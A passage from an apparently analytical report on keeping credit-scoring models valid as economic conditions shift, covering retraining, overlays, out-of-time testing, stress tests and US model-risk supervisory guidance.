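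| Policy | Mean AUC | Mean calibration error | Volatility | Assumed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 0.608 | 3.5 points | 0.032 | 0 |
| Recalibrated yearly | 0.608 | 2.6 points | 0.042 | 9 |
| Retrained yearly | 0.661 | 2.5 points | 0.031 | 45 |
| Updated when triggered | 0.641 | 3.2 points | 0.029 | 12 |

Volatility here is the average year-to-year change in AUC plus the average year-to-year change in calibration error, counting changes in either direction. The triggered policy achieved about 60% of the AUC gain from yearly retraining and cost 73% less. Under the researchers' weights, one retraining and two recalibrations should cost 7, so the policy's reported cost of 12 probably includes 5 for fitting the first model.

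Retraining may have helped more by adding data than by making the data more recent. LendingClub's files list only about 8,000 loans from before 2010, while the retrained models had hundreds of thousands by the later years. In the study by Shoeibi and colleagues, whose first models had far more data, retraining after three years raised the AUC by at most 0.016, compared with an average of 0.053 on the LendingClub data. Testing a fifth policy, in which a model is trained once on a large sample and never retrained, would have helped to separate the two effects.

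Yearly updating also relies on outcomes that were not yet known. LendingClub's loans ran for three or five years, but the model for 2015 trained on loans from 2012 to 2014, most of which borrowers were still repaying. A lender that waited for complete results on three-year loans could have used only loans from 2011 or earlier. Rahman and Tabassum acknowledge that they assume every outcome is known within the year. This assumption favours every policy that updates the model, and most directly yearly recalibration, which uses only the latest year.

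The triggered policy had a further advantage because the researchers tried 23 distinct versions on the same nine years and chose the one with the lowest volatility within a cost limit. A version with one fewer recalibration had almost the same AUC, a lower cost and a smaller calibration error (2.6 points instead of 3.2). A lender that sets prices from its PDs would have preferred that version.

Differences in volatility are also uncertain. The 95% ranges are 0.026 to 0.069 for the triggered policy, 0.028 to 0.066 for yearly retraining and 0.033 to 0.078 for the model left alone. That model's measured volatility, 0.032, falls outside its own range. To calculate the ranges, the researchers redrew the nine years at random, which puts distant years next to each other and exaggerates the changes between them. When they counted only changes for the worse, yearly retraining was the steadiest policy.

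Yearly recalibration was the most volatile, which is plausible because it always corrects last year's error. If the invented lender's default rate alternated between 8% and 12.8%, setting each year's PDs to match the previous year's default rate would leave them off by 4.8 percentage points every year. A fixed average of 10.4% would be off by 2.4 points.

The trigger has a serious gap, because the policy does nothing when the features have barely shifted, however large the calibration error. In both of the invented lender's loss-making cases, the mix of applicants stays the same, so a rule of this kind would never be triggered. A lender can avoid this by letting errors in the PDs trigger a review even when the features have not shifted.

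### Competition between old and new models

Before replacing a model, many lenders test the current one, called the champion, against possible replacements, called challengers. *PDx* (Amed, Hang and Banerjee, 2025) automates this comparison. Each month or quarter, the system trains four types of model, both on all the data so far and on a moving window that drops the oldest loans as new ones arrive. The paper calls the first method recalibration, but it is retraining because it refits the whole model. The system then compares the challengers with the champion on the most recent loans with known outcomes and uses the best model to score the next applicants.

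They tested the system on LendingClub loans, loans backed by the US Small Business Administration, and loans for two-wheeled vehicles in India. For comparison, they also kept the first champion model in use throughout.

| Loans | First model's AUC, period 1 | Same model, period 12 | Updated model, period 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LendingClub (months) | 0.697 | 0.679 | 0.701 |
| US small businesses (quarters) | 0.938 | 0.889 | 0.948 |
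| Indian two-wheelers (months) | 0.657 | 0.599 | 0.628 |

Updating helped in all three cases, but it did not stop the decline for the Indian loans. A summary in the paper lists the updated model's AUC on those loans as 0.725, but the month-by-month results show 0.628, which fits the reported gain of about 3 points. The small-business figures may also be unreliable, because an AUC above 0.9 is so high for credit that one of the features may have revealed the outcome.

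These tests were more realistic than Rahman and Tabassum's in one respect, because Amed and colleagues left a gap between the last validation loans and the first new applicants so that the outcomes of those loans would be known. The gap could be short because they counted LendingClub borrowers as defaulters if they fell 90 days behind within 12 months, and the Indian borrowers if they fell 30 days behind within three months. A lender that waits two years before labelling borrowers would get its challengers much later.

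Neither way of choosing the training data was consistently better. On both the LendingClub and the Indian loans, the champion was sometimes a model trained on all past loans and sometimes one trained on a moving window. The best type of model also changed on the Indian loans, from a random forest to gradient boosting.

The algorithm picks the contest's winner by AUC, which is a problem for a lender that prices by PD. Suppose default rates in the invented lender's two bands rise from 5% and 20% to 8% and 32%, and a challenger learns the new rates. It ranks borrowers exactly as the old model does, so their AUCs are equal. A challenger has to score strictly higher to win, so the lender would keep using the old PDs. Judging the contest on calibration as well as AUC would solve this.

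### Correcting forecasts during a crisis

Since 2020, an accounting standard called CECL (current expected credit loss) has required large US banks to hold reserves for the losses they expect over a loan's whole life. Their loss estimates depend on models and economic forecasts. *Model Risk Under CECL* (Canals-Cerdá, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, examines how lenders could have corrected such estimates in the last two crises. Canals-Cerdá sorted car loans from banks and credit unions into eight groups by credit score and loan size, then used unemployment and its recent change to predict defaults over nine quarters. He gave the models the actual path of unemployment, so their errors can't come from bad economic forecasts.

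A model fitted to loans from 2001 to 2005 predicted far too few defaults in the 2007–2009 recession. Adding loans from 2006 and 2007 improved it greatly, and adding those from 2008 helped a little more. Canals-Cerdá concludes that even some exposure to new conditions can improve a model significantly. But this data comes late for a lender in the middle of a crisis, because a loan from December 2007 doesn't complete its nine quarters until March 2010, months after the recession ended.

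During the pandemic, by contrast, a model fitted to loans from 2001 to 2017 predicted a dramatic rise in defaults that never happened. Canals-Cerdá tried refitting the model with loans up to 2020 and, separately, removing the unemployment variable from the old model. The two corrections gave almost the same predictions, which were much closer to the actual default rates. Removing unemployment requires no new loan outcomes, so a bank could have done it in the spring of 2020.

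But the bank would have needed to know that it was the right choice. A similar test on credit cards found that the model that included unemployment responded faster in the 2007–2009 recession, while the one without it did much better in the pandemic. Unemployment rose in both, but the amount of government help that reached borrowers differed. Canals-Cerdá recommends keeping several models ready and comparing them, which at least shows a bank how much depends on choosing the right one. He also suggests comparing predictions with early results in each risk group, since defaults among the riskiest borrowers rose sooner in the 2007–2009 recession.

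### Overlays, and why banks needed them

Most banks corrected their pandemic forecasts with manual adjustments, called overlays. Canals-Cerdá reviewed the public reports of ten large US banks and found that they relied heavily on overlays. The banks doubted that relief would last and often left out some of its benefits when setting reserves. Reserves rose steeply in early 2020, while the losses banks booked fell to record lows. At best, the overlays moved forecasts in the right direction, but not far enough. Canals-Cerdá sees heavy use of them as a sign of weak models, because an overlay leaves the cause of the error in place.

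The argument for them is that they are quick. He cites a 2022 report that US banks take an average of 12 weeks to validate one of their most important models, and four to six weeks for the others. A retrained model therefore cannot help in the first months of a shock, even if the data to retrain it exist.

An overlay works best when the lender knows whom the problem affects. In the earlier example, payment holidays hid the missed payments of 500 risky borrowers, which raised the default rate in the invented lender's safe band to 5.9%. Raising the whole band's PD to 5.9% would restore the average margin of 2. But the lender would then charge everyone in the band 5.5, although 8,000 of them cost it 3 and 500 cost it 12. If it instead asked applicants whether they had taken a payment holiday and treated those who had as risky, it would charge most applicants correctly, but overcharge anyone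 who took a holiday without needing one.

An overlay can also stay in place after the reason for it has passed. A lender can guard against this by recording the overlay's cause, size and end date at the start, and then comparing the adjusted and unadjusted PDs with the defaults that follow. If the unadjusted PDs are closer, the lender should remove the overlay.

### Lending less, human review and withdrawal

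Limiting lending can reduce losses before anyone knows what is wrong with the model, but some limits work only if the model still ranks borrowers correctly. Refusing the risky band would help the invented lender if risk had risen in both bands, but would increase its losses if the two bands had swapped places. A cap on the total amount lent, or on the size of each loan, doesn't depend on the ranking, so halving every loan would halve the loss in either case.

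Human review is harder to scale. In the experiment at a US car lender, staff also did worse than an algorithm on complicated loans, so sending them every doubtful application could lead to worse decisions. Staff help most when they can find out something that isn't in the file. During a wave of layoffs, for example, the invented lender might pay for its phone call to the employer only when an applicant works in an affected industry.

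A lender that withdraws a model needs something to replace it. *Normalizing Pandemic Data for Credit Scoring* (Breeden, 2025) reports that many lenders replaced advanced scores during the pandemic with simple decision trees based on credit bureau scores. These trees were easy to understand and adjust, but pandemic relief had inflated the bureau scores too, so the trees had part of the same problem. A useful fallback relies on something the withdrawn model did not, such as recent bank statements or a larger deposit.

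Stopping all lending, as many online business lenders did in March 2020, avoids the risk of new loans, but it also removes the evidence that would show when it is safe to start again. A lender that can afford to keep making a few small loans learns more.

### How retraining can make a model worse

Retraining assumes that the newest data are a better guide to the next applicants than the older data they replace or outweigh, but after an unusual period the newest data may be a worse guide. Breeden writes that most lenders have either left 2020 and 2021 out of their training data or included them without adjustment, and that bank examiners disagree about which to require.

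His results give some idea of the harm. He fitted scores to Fannie Mae mortgages in separate two-year periods and tested each on the others. In 2022–2023, the score trained on 2020–2021 ranked borrowers slightly worse than the one trained on 2018–2019, with an AUC of about 0.755 compared with 0.775. (He reports Gini coefficients, which equal twice the AUC minus 1.) These figures don't measure calibration, which data distorted by relief could damage much more.

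Breeden proposes a correction. He first splits the log-odds of default into three parts:

log-odds = effect of the loan's age + effect of the calendar date + effect of the vintage.

He then fixes the age and date effects while fitting the score, so that it learns only how borrowers differ from one another. This raised the AUC on 2020–2021 data by about 0.14, but the gain was roughly the same for scores trained in every period, including those trained without pandemic data. The tests used the actual date effects, so the gain probably comes from knowing which months were bad, which no lender could have known in advance. On 2022–2023 data, the correction did not improve the score trained in the pandemic, so it remains unproven as a way to clean training data.

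Retraining can also remove the last downturn from a model's training data. If a model had been retrained in January 2020 on a ten-year window, which Xu used for mortgages, its data would have started in 2010, after the worst of the financial crisis. Giving more weight to recent loans has a similar effect. *A Set-Sequence Model for Time Series* (2025) describes loan-delinquency models that improved when researchers refitted them every year and halved a loan's weight for every 24 months of age. At that rate, a ten-year-old loan has 1/32 the weight of a new one.

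Whether this loss matters depends on whether the old conditions return. *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this on software agents that learn by trial and error in simulated environments. Agents that favoured recent experience scored 146 points higher than those that treated all stored experience alike when the environment changed permanently, but 287 points lower when the old conditions often returned. Discarding old data could be justified after a large permanent change, but not after a small one.

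Evidence from other fields on whether retraining helps is mixed. *ADAPT* (2025), on detecting malicious phone apps, found that models retrained every month became worse at recognising the first year's apps in one collection, while in another a neural network became better at it. *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests* (2025) reports that a recession-detection program frozen in 1978 would still have given early warnings about one month after each recession began, as fast as the retrained version. Its final confirmations would have taken 7.8 months instead of 4.8.

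Leaving a crisis out of the training data sometimes improves a model. In *Can You Delete a Year of Market Data?* (2026), removing a crisis year improved later predictions of financial markets wherever that year fell in the training window, while removing a recent calm year generally made them worse. The paper doesn't explain why. For mortgages, however, Kiefer and Mayock found that mixing good and bad years generally made simple models more stable. A lender can test its model with and without the crisis years. It can also use old data selectively. *Memento* (2026) describes a system at Meta that retrieves the past examples most relevant to current conditions and retrains its advertising models on them, which worked better than replaying old examples at random. A credit lender could similarly fit the ranking of borrowers to a long history that includes a downturn, then set the level of the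 PDs with a one-number recalibration on recent loans.

The third danger is that the lender's own decisions limit the data available for retraining. Rejected applicants produce no repayment outcomes, so retraining can correct a group's estimated probability of default (PD) if it is too low, but not if it is so high that the lender rejects the whole group.

Suppose the invented lender retrains its model in a downturn, estimates PDs of 8% for the safe band and 32% for the risky band, and refuses anyone with a PD above 25%. The economy then recovers, and the true rates return to 5% and 20%. New loans soon correct the safe band's estimate. The risky band gets no new loans, so its estimate stays at 32% however often the lender retrains, and a moving window eventually drops the old loans that defaulted at 20%. The lender loses a fifth of its planned profit, and 2,000 people who could have borrowed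 at a fair price are refused credit. A challenger model trained on the same approved loans can't reveal the error, and Amed and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own data. Approving a few of the refused applicants at random would show that their risk had fallen.

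## How can a model be tested for conditions it has not yet met?

Retraining and recalibration both need outcomes from the new conditions, so a lender can use them only after the first losses. To estimate before release how a model will perform in a downturn, the lender can leave loans from some past economic conditions out of the training data and test the model on them. The conclusions it can draw depend on which loans it leaves out.

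| Test | Training loans | Test loans | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random hold-out | Most loans from every period | Other loans from the same periods | The model works for more loans from the same mix of periods |
| Single out-of-time test | Loans from before a date | Loans from one later period | The model survived one particular gap |
| Rolling tests | Loans from before each of several dates | Loans from after each date | Performance varied by this much over the conditions those dates covered |
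| Left-out regime | Loans with no outcomes in that regime | Loans from that regime | The model survived one kind of change it had not seen |
| Stress test | Any past loans | An invented economy | The lender could bear the loss if borrowers behaved as assumed |

### How a random split leaks information about later conditions

How to split data into training and test sets depends on what the model is for. *Beyond IID* (2026), which presents a benchmark of 142 datasets, gives the example of two people with the same payment records. One looks for fraud in past transactions and can test the model on a random sample of them. The other wants to stop fraud in new transactions and has to test on transactions made after those in the training set, because a random split would overstate how well the model does.

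Suppose the invented lender has 5,000 loans from calm years, when its two bands defaulted at 5% and 20%, and 5,000 from a downturn, when they defaulted at 8% and 32%. It shuffles the loans and trains a model on 80% of them. The model learns PDs of 6.5% and 26% and predicts a default rate of 10.4% for the held-out loans. This matches their actual rate, so the model looks accurate, but its predictions are 2.4 percentage points too high for the calm years and 2.4 too low for the downturn.

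The leak gets worse if any feature reveals when a loan was granted, as the interest rate often does. The model can then learn that loans at certain rates default more, and it will correctly predict the outcomes of the held-out downturn loans because it has trained on thousands of others from the same downturn. When the next downturn starts, the model won't have trained on any loans from it.

*Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* measures this leak in Fannie Mae mortgages. The paper adds a component to a default model that summarises each borrower's payment record differently depending on unemployment and house prices. The component raised the AUC by about 0.054 when the training and test loans came from a random split of recent years, but by about 0.005 when the model was trained on 2015 loans and tested on 2017 loans. The paper attributes the larger gain to the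 component's ability to identify which year a loan came from.

In another test, the component used the calendar date instead of economic data. On a random split of loans from 2004 to 2010, the date raised the AUC by 0.013 to 0.015, about as much as the economic data did. When the model was trained on loans issued up to 2005 and tested on loans from 2007–2009, the date lowered the AUC by 0.021 to 0.046. A builder who used only the random split would have kept a feature that made the model's predictions worse in the crisis.

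### Testing on later loans

A single out-of-time test removes this leak. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026) reports such a test of three models. All three had somewhat lower AUCs on the later loans but ranked in the same order. This is useful evidence about only that later period, whether it was easy or hard.

A rolling test trains and tests a model from several starting dates. At each date, the lender trains on all the data it would have had by then and tests on the loans that follow. *Beyond IID* builds its time-based tests this way and skips any date that would leave less than half of the data for training. *DefaultGNN* (2026), which studies company defaults, instead varies the gap between the training and test years. It trained models on 2018 data and tested them on each year from 2019 to 2023. Two standard methods lost much more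 accuracy over the longer gaps than the paper's own model.

When a lender with two-year loans tests its model as of a past date, the data it would have had then excludes loans made in the previous two years, because their outcomes were still incomplete. Results from neighbouring test dates also overlap. A lender that tests its model on every quarter of a five-year calm period gets 20 results, but they only show how the model performs in calm conditions.

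### Leaving out a whole downturn

A lender can test a model on unfamiliar conditions by training it without data from 2007–2010 and then applying it to loans from those years. The training data must exclude every loan whose outcome falls in that period, even if the loan was granted earlier. For two-year loans, this also excludes those granted in 2005 and 2006.

Whether to train on loans made after 2010 depends on the question. Including them gives the model more data and tests whether it can handle a gap in the years it was trained on. But those loans reflect the stricter lending that followed the crisis, which nobody could have learned from in 2006. A test of what a lender could have achieved then must use only the earlier loans.

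The main test in *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* trains models on earlier mortgages and tests them on later ones. The models predict whether a borrower with a year-old mortgage will fall 90 days behind in the next two years. The basic model had an AUC of 0.885 on a random split and 0.857 when trained on loans issued up to 2005 and tested on those from 2007–2009, so its ranking of borrowers held up fairly well. AUC doesn't measure the level of risk, which changed far more. About 1.3% of the 2004 loans defaulted in the two-year window, compared with 9.8% of the 2007 loans.

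However, the data still included part of the crisis. A mortgage from December 2005 was scored in December 2006, and its outcome ran until December 2008, a year into the recession. The paper avoids this problem in its pandemic test by dropping all loans from 2017–2019, because their outcomes could run into 2020. The same rule would have removed most of the 2005 loans if applied to the earlier crisis.

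A downturn left out of training also stops being a fair test once the builder has used it to improve the model. If the lender tries 20 versions and keeps the one that does best on 2007–2010, it has in effect trained on those years. It helps to write down the test and the passing mark beforehand, as was done for most of the paper's comparisons. Luck can also affect the result. Changing only the random numbers used in training moved the basic model's crisis AUC by 0.014 when the model had three inputs from the payment record, but by only 0.001 when it had six.

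### Why the number of downturns matters more than the number of loans

Borrowers in the same downturn face the same unemployment, house prices and government relief, so data from more of their loans describes that downturn more precisely but doesn't show how other downturns differ.

Suppose default rates in downturns average 12.8% for the invented lender but vary from one downturn to the next, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If the lender estimates the average from R downturns, its standard error is

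√[(3² + s²) ÷ R],

where s is the chance error in measuring each downturn's default rate. With 10,000 loans per downturn, s is 0.33 points. Four downturns then give a standard error of 1.51 points. A million loans per downturn would reduce it only to 1.50, but four more downturns of 10,000 loans each would reduce it to 1.07.

The same limit applies to passing a test. Suppose a model has passed in n independent, comparable downturns, and its chance of failing in any one of them is f. The chance of n passes in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on f is the value at which such a run would have only a 5% chance:

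upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a credit model has passed tests on four downturns and failed none, the 95% upper confidence limit on its chance of failing in the next one is about 53%, assuming downturns are independent and the chance of failure is the same in each. The limit is 95% after one pass and 26% after ten, and it takes 29 passes to get below 10%. The United States had six recessions from 1980 to 2020, so at that rate 29 would take roughly two centuries.

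The 53% is the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with the record, rather than a forecast. Someone who started by considering every failure rate equally likely would, after four passes, put the chance of failure in the next downturn at one in six, which is still too high for a lender that could not survive the failure.

Both figures rest on generous assumptions. Downturns are not independent, because governments and lenders react to the previous one, and the recessions of 2001, 2007–2009 and 2020 showed that they are hardly comparable. Few lenders have usable records from four downturns, and those that do have usually changed their products and credit files over that time. If the builder chose the model partly because it did well in those four downturns, passing them is even weaker evidence.

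A second set of loans from the same downturn doesn't increase the number of economic episodes in a test. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* repeats its crisis test on Freddie Mac mortgages and describes this as a replication on a new population within the same economic episode. Regional slumps can add some independent evidence, since one state may suffer while others do well, but they aren't fully independent because all states share the same interest rates and federal relief.

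### Stress tests with invented scenarios

Because there have been so few downturns, lenders also use hypothetical ones. In a stress test, the lender specifies an economic path, such as a four-point rise in unemployment, and calculates how much it would lose on its loans. The one-factor formula introduced earlier is a simple way to do this. If the invented lender's PDs are long-run averages and ρ is 0.15, an economy two standard deviations worse than average would produce default rates of 17% and 47% in its two bands. The overall default rate would be 23%, and the lender would lose 7.1 per 100 lent.

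This calculation tests the lender's finances. It assumes the model is right about how borrowers respond to the economy, so it can't reveal errors in that part of the model. Since the effect of unemployment on defaults has been so unstable, a lender should run each scenario with several estimates of that effect and look at the worst result as well as the middle one.

Testing can also start from a failure and work back to the conditions that would cause it. The margin disappears when 11.3% of loans default. The formula gives that rate when the economy is about 0.8 standard deviations worse than average, which would happen in more than one year in five. This is useful to know before release, and calculating it doesn't require predicting the next recession.

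The formula never reverses the two bands, so the lender has to write that scenario by hand. The reversed scenario has no assigned probability, and its default rate of 14.4% is well below the severe scenario's 23%, but it would prompt the lender to watch each band separately.

### Putting the economy into the model

If unrecorded economic conditions cause much of the trouble, recording them is an obvious remedy, but it is hard to test with data from so few economic cycles. A formula with a constant and weights for unemployment and house prices has three adjustable numbers, so it can usually match any three periods' average default rates exactly. A perfect fit to one calm period and two downturns is therefore no evidence that the weights are right.

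*Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* compares two ways of using the same unemployment and house-price data. The simpler way added the data as extra input columns, which raised the AUC by 0.0167 on the random split but lowered it by 0.0020 in the crisis. The model used decision trees, which split loans at thresholds found in the training data. Unemployment in that data had stayed between 4.4% and 5.6%, so the trees had no threshold to separate 5.6% from 10%.

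In the other version, the economic data changed how the model summarised the payment record, such as how quickly old arrears lost weight. This raised the crisis AUC by 0.015 to 0.021 on the Fannie Mae loans and by 0.006 to 0.013 on the Freddie Mac loans. In the pandemic, the gain fell to between 0.004 and 0.005 on the Fannie Mae loans and was too small to distinguish from chance on the Freddie Mac loans.

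These results favour building the economy into the structure of a model, but they come from a single-author preprint covering two episodes. The crisis gain came mainly from ranking loans from different years against each other, with 2007 loans correctly rated as riskier than 2009 ones. This helps a lender set prices over time but does little to help it choose between two people who apply on the same day. When the training data stopped at 2004, the gain fell to between 0.004 and 0.009. The paper's explanation is that one year of loans contains too little economic variation to learn from. But this was also the only training set whose outcomes ended before 2008, so part of the larger gain may depend on having seen the start of the crisis.

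### Averaging over the cycle or tracking current conditions

Lenders can also choose what the probability of default (PD) measures. A through-the-cycle PD is an average over good and bad years, while a point-in-time PD reflects current conditions. Accounting rules for expected losses, such as CECL, use point-in-time PDs with economic forecasts as inputs.

The two approaches fail at different times. If the invented lender averages its PDs over three calm years for every downturn year, it charges an average of 7.52 per 100 lent and loses only 0.16 in a downturn. If it tracks current conditions instead, it charges 6.80 in calm years, so it loses 0.88 on loans made just before a downturn it fails to foresee. If it then raises its PDs to downturn levels just as the economy recovers, it charges 9.68 for loans that cost it 4.80, and many applicants will go elsewhere.

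A lender that uses the cycle average can also misjudge how often downturns occur and still make money. If they took up 40% of years instead of 25%, it would earn about 1.6 per 100 lent on average. In a long calm period, though, a rival that tracks current conditions can undercut it every year.

Point-in-time and cycle-average PDs also differ in how easily a lender can test them. A lender can check a point-in-time PD against each year's defaults, although the test is hard only when the economy turns. A cycle-average PD should be too high in most years and too low in a few, so only a complete cycle can confirm its level. With roughly one recession every eight years, a cycle-average model could be wrong for most of a decade before the default data clearly showed the error. A lender can reduce this problem by stating separate default rates for calm years and downturns, along with the share of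 years it assumes for each, so that every year tests part of the estimate.

### Training methods that look for stable relationships

Another approach is to train the model to ignore relationships that hold only in some periods. In invariant risk minimisation, the best-known method of this kind, the builder groups the training loans by period and adds a penalty whenever rescaling the shared model's output would fit one period better. The builder hopes the remaining relationships reflect causes of default, which should still apply in new conditions.

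Models limited to causal features have a poor record on tables of data. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) ran 16 prediction tasks in fields such as health, employment and education. For each task, they compared models that used only the features that plausibly cause the outcome with models that used all the features. The models with all features were more accurate on every task, in both familiar and new settings, and the causal models' accuracy fell by just as much from familiar settings to new ones. Training methods based on causal ideas did no better than ordinary training on the same causal features.

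*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) objects that the study didn't test the theory, because several of the supposedly causal features had an unstable relationship with the outcome, which violates the theory's assumptions. This is a fair point about the theory, but it is of little help to a lender, which can't check in advance whether a feature's relationship with the outcome will stay stable.

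*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) found that robust training methods could narrow the gap in accuracy between familiar and new data, but also lowered accuracy on the familiar data. A model can therefore narrow the gap without becoming more accurate on the new data. *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2025) cites other studies in which invariance methods did not consistently beat ordinary training, and proposes giving more weight to recent data instead.

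Most of this evidence concerns shifts between places or groups of people, so it may not apply fully to shifts over time. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025) studied shifts over time in *Temporal Generalization*, using text and images. They tried averaging the weights of successive past models and projecting the weights' recent trend into the future. None of their methods consistently beat using the latest model.

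Methods that look for stable relationships have disappointed partly because they have few past regimes to learn from, and a pattern that held in two regimes is weak evidence about a third. In the invented lender's calm years and its ordinary downturn, the risky band defaulted four times as often as the safe one. Such a method would rely on this relationship and fail in the economy where the safe band defaults more often.

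### Forecasting which model will hold up

A more modest aim is to predict which of two existing models will do better on later loans. Yoshida, Schiozer and colleagues (2026) tried this on small-business loans in *Forecasting Out-of-Time Credit Scoring Model Risk*, a working paper from the Central Bank of Brazil. They treated each of the five largest banks as its own group and the remaining banks as a sixth, then compared a model fitted to each group's loans with one fitted to loans from the whole country. Repeating this at eight dates from 2014 to 2017 gave 48 comparisons. They measured each model's performance by the correlation between its predictions and actual defaults.

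The bank's own model won 42 of the 48 comparisons on held-out loans from the same date, but only 26 on loans from 12 months later. The hold-out test was therefore a poor predictor of which model would perform better on later loans.

Yoshida and colleagues then tried to pick the later winner using only the new borrowers' scores and the old loans' outcomes:

- The shrinkage method measures how strongly defaults rose with each model's predictions on held-out loans. It assumes that this slope stays the same, multiplies it by the spread of the model's predictions for the new borrowers, and picks the model with the larger result.
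- The Monte Carlo method averages the two models' predictions for each new loan and treats the average as the true PD. It simulates defaults 1,000 times and picks the model that correlates better with them.
- The Bayesian method divides the scores into ranges and assumes that each range keeps its old default rate. From the number of new borrowers in each range, it estimates how far above average the future defaulters will score, and picks the model that separates them more clearly.

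| Way of choosing | Correct picks out of 48 | Average shortfall in correlation when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinkage | 26 | 0.0225 |
| Monte Carlo | 34 | 0.0160 |
| Bayesian | 32 | 0.0119 |
| Best on held-out loans, after excluding models with a PSI above 0.10 | 30 | 0.0137 |

The Monte Carlo method made four more correct picks than the simple hold-out rule, but its mistakes cost slightly more. The paper's 79.2% figure comes from using whichever method worked best for each bank. That choice requires knowing the results in advance, so the figure doesn't measure what a bank could have achieved.

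The Monte Carlo method is simpler than it looks. As long as all predictions lie between 0 and 1, the expected difference between the two simulated correlations is proportional to

(σ_A − σ_B) × (1 − r),

where σ_A and σ_B are the standard deviations of the models' predictions for the new borrowers and r is the correlation between those predictions. The method therefore picks the model whose predictions vary more. This often makes sense, because a good model separates borrowers widely, but an overfitted model can have widely spread predictions too.

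The 48 comparisons provide less evidence than 48 independent ones would, because they involve the same six groups at six-month intervals and their outcomes overlap. The period also includes only one Brazilian recession. Correlation, like the AUC, doesn't measure whether the PDs are too high or too low overall. The methods can help a bank choose between two candidate models, but they don't establish that the better one is good enough to set prices.

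### A validity claim with a date on it

None of these tests can justify an open-ended statement that a model is valid. They can support a limited claim that lists the conditions covered and says when it lapses. Sudjianto and Zhang recommend starting from the model's business purpose, asking what could go wrong, and turning each danger into something measurable with a limit on acceptable risk. For the invented lender, whose records cover only calm years, a claim made in January 2027 might read as follows:

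| Part of the claim | The lender's statement |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Pricing and reserves for two-year loans. Any other use needs its own evidence. |
| Population | Applicants who meet the current approval rules, with no more than 30% of loans in the risky band. |
| Conditions covered | Unemployment between 3.5% and 5%, no general payment relief, and no change in how the lender screens applicants or in the share of loans it sells. |
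| Conditions not covered | Downturns. If defaults rose to 8% and 32%, the lender would lose 0.88 per 100 lent. |
| Tolerances | Default rates within 1.5 percentage points of the PD in each band, and an AUC of at least 0.63. |
| Signals that suspend it | Unemployment above 5% for three months, a new relief scheme, a change in what credit files record, or 20 or more defaults by month six in a quarter's 1,250 loans. |
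| During suspension | The lender halves the size of new loans until it has reviewed the PDs. |
| Review date | October 2027, then every six months. The claim lapses at the end of April 2029 unless the lender renews it. |

The lender based these limits on its profit margin and its data. An error of 1.5 points would cost 0.9 per 100 lent, a little under half of the planned profit. An error of that size is also large enough to measure, because chance alone moves the risky band's default rate by about 0.9 points when the band has 2,000 loans.

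Some suspensions will be false alarms. Even when nothing is wrong, a quarter's loans will produce 20 early defaults about 3% of the time, so over eight quarters the lender has roughly a one in five chance of suspending a sound model at least once. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much a few months of smaller loans would cost compared with lending at the old prices through a downturn.

The review and expiry dates are based on when evidence on the first quarter's loans arrives. The lender will have six-month default data on those loans by the first review, and complete two-year results a month before the claim expires.

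## What do supervisors and laws require after a model is in use?

The hypothetical lender set its own review dates and could miss all of them for two years before its losses became obvious. Outside pressure might prevent that. US bank supervisors recommend continued checks but no longer suggest a minimum frequency. EU law requires checks at least once a year, but only for models that banks use to calculate how much capital they must hold. The EU's newer law on AI covers more lenders, but it will exempt credit models already in use when its requirements take effect, unless their design changes significantly.

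### US guidance since April 2026

The Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervise US banks. On 17 April 2026 they replaced SR 11-7, their guidance on managing models since 2011, with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) divides validation into three parts. To judge conceptual soundness, the bank examines the model's design, assumptions and data, and the tests its developers ran. In outcomes analysis, it compares the model's outputs with what happened. In ongoing monitoring, it checks whether the model still performs as expected given changes in products, exposures, activities, clients, the relevance of the data or market conditions.

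That list covers most of the invented lender's problems. Riskier applicants are a change in clients, and a downturn is a change in market conditions. Payment holidays make credit files less relevant, and selling more loans and no longer phoning employers are changes in the lender's activities.

If outcomes stay outside the bank's own limits, the agencies suggest that it may need to adjust, recalibrate or redevelop the model, and they also mention overlays. The choice depends on the bank's policy, and the guidance doesn't explain how to match the remedy to the fault. For example, a bank could use a listed remedy by recalibrating a model that ranks borrowers in the wrong order, even though recalibration generally doesn't change the ranking.

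Under SR 26-2, how much oversight a model needs depends on its materiality, which combines how much business relies on its output with what the bank uses it for. A bank would still monitor the performance of models it considers immaterial and watch for conditions that could make them more material.

The guidance, however, sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it. The agencies can still act against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor model management, but these are easier to show after a loss.

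The guidance also leaves out many lenders. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. If the invented lender's 10,000 loans averaged $31,000, they would total $310 million, about 1% of that threshold. The guidance may still apply to a smaller bank that has many complex models or does business beyond ordinary community banking. Online lenders and car makers' finance arms often fall outside it because they aren't banks.

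SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions on their own) because they are new and changing quickly. It still covers a gradient boosting model that estimates PDs, but not a language model that reads loan applications.

### What the 2011 guidance asked for

The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, applied to banks of every size, though it expected less of small ones. It ran to 21 pages, compared with 12 for SR 26-2, and described the problem of ageing models more directly. It warned that banks may use a model outside the environment it was designed for "inadvertently as market conditions or customer behavior changes". On that view, leaving a model alone in a changing economy is a form of misuse. SR 26-2 keeps the warning about misuse but drops this explanation.

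The two documents also differ on testing. In 2011 the agencies wrote that banks should test models under a variety of market conditions, including scenarios outside the range of ordinary expectations. The 2026 document lists out-of-time tests as one of several things that testing may include. The 2011 document's section on testing does not name them.

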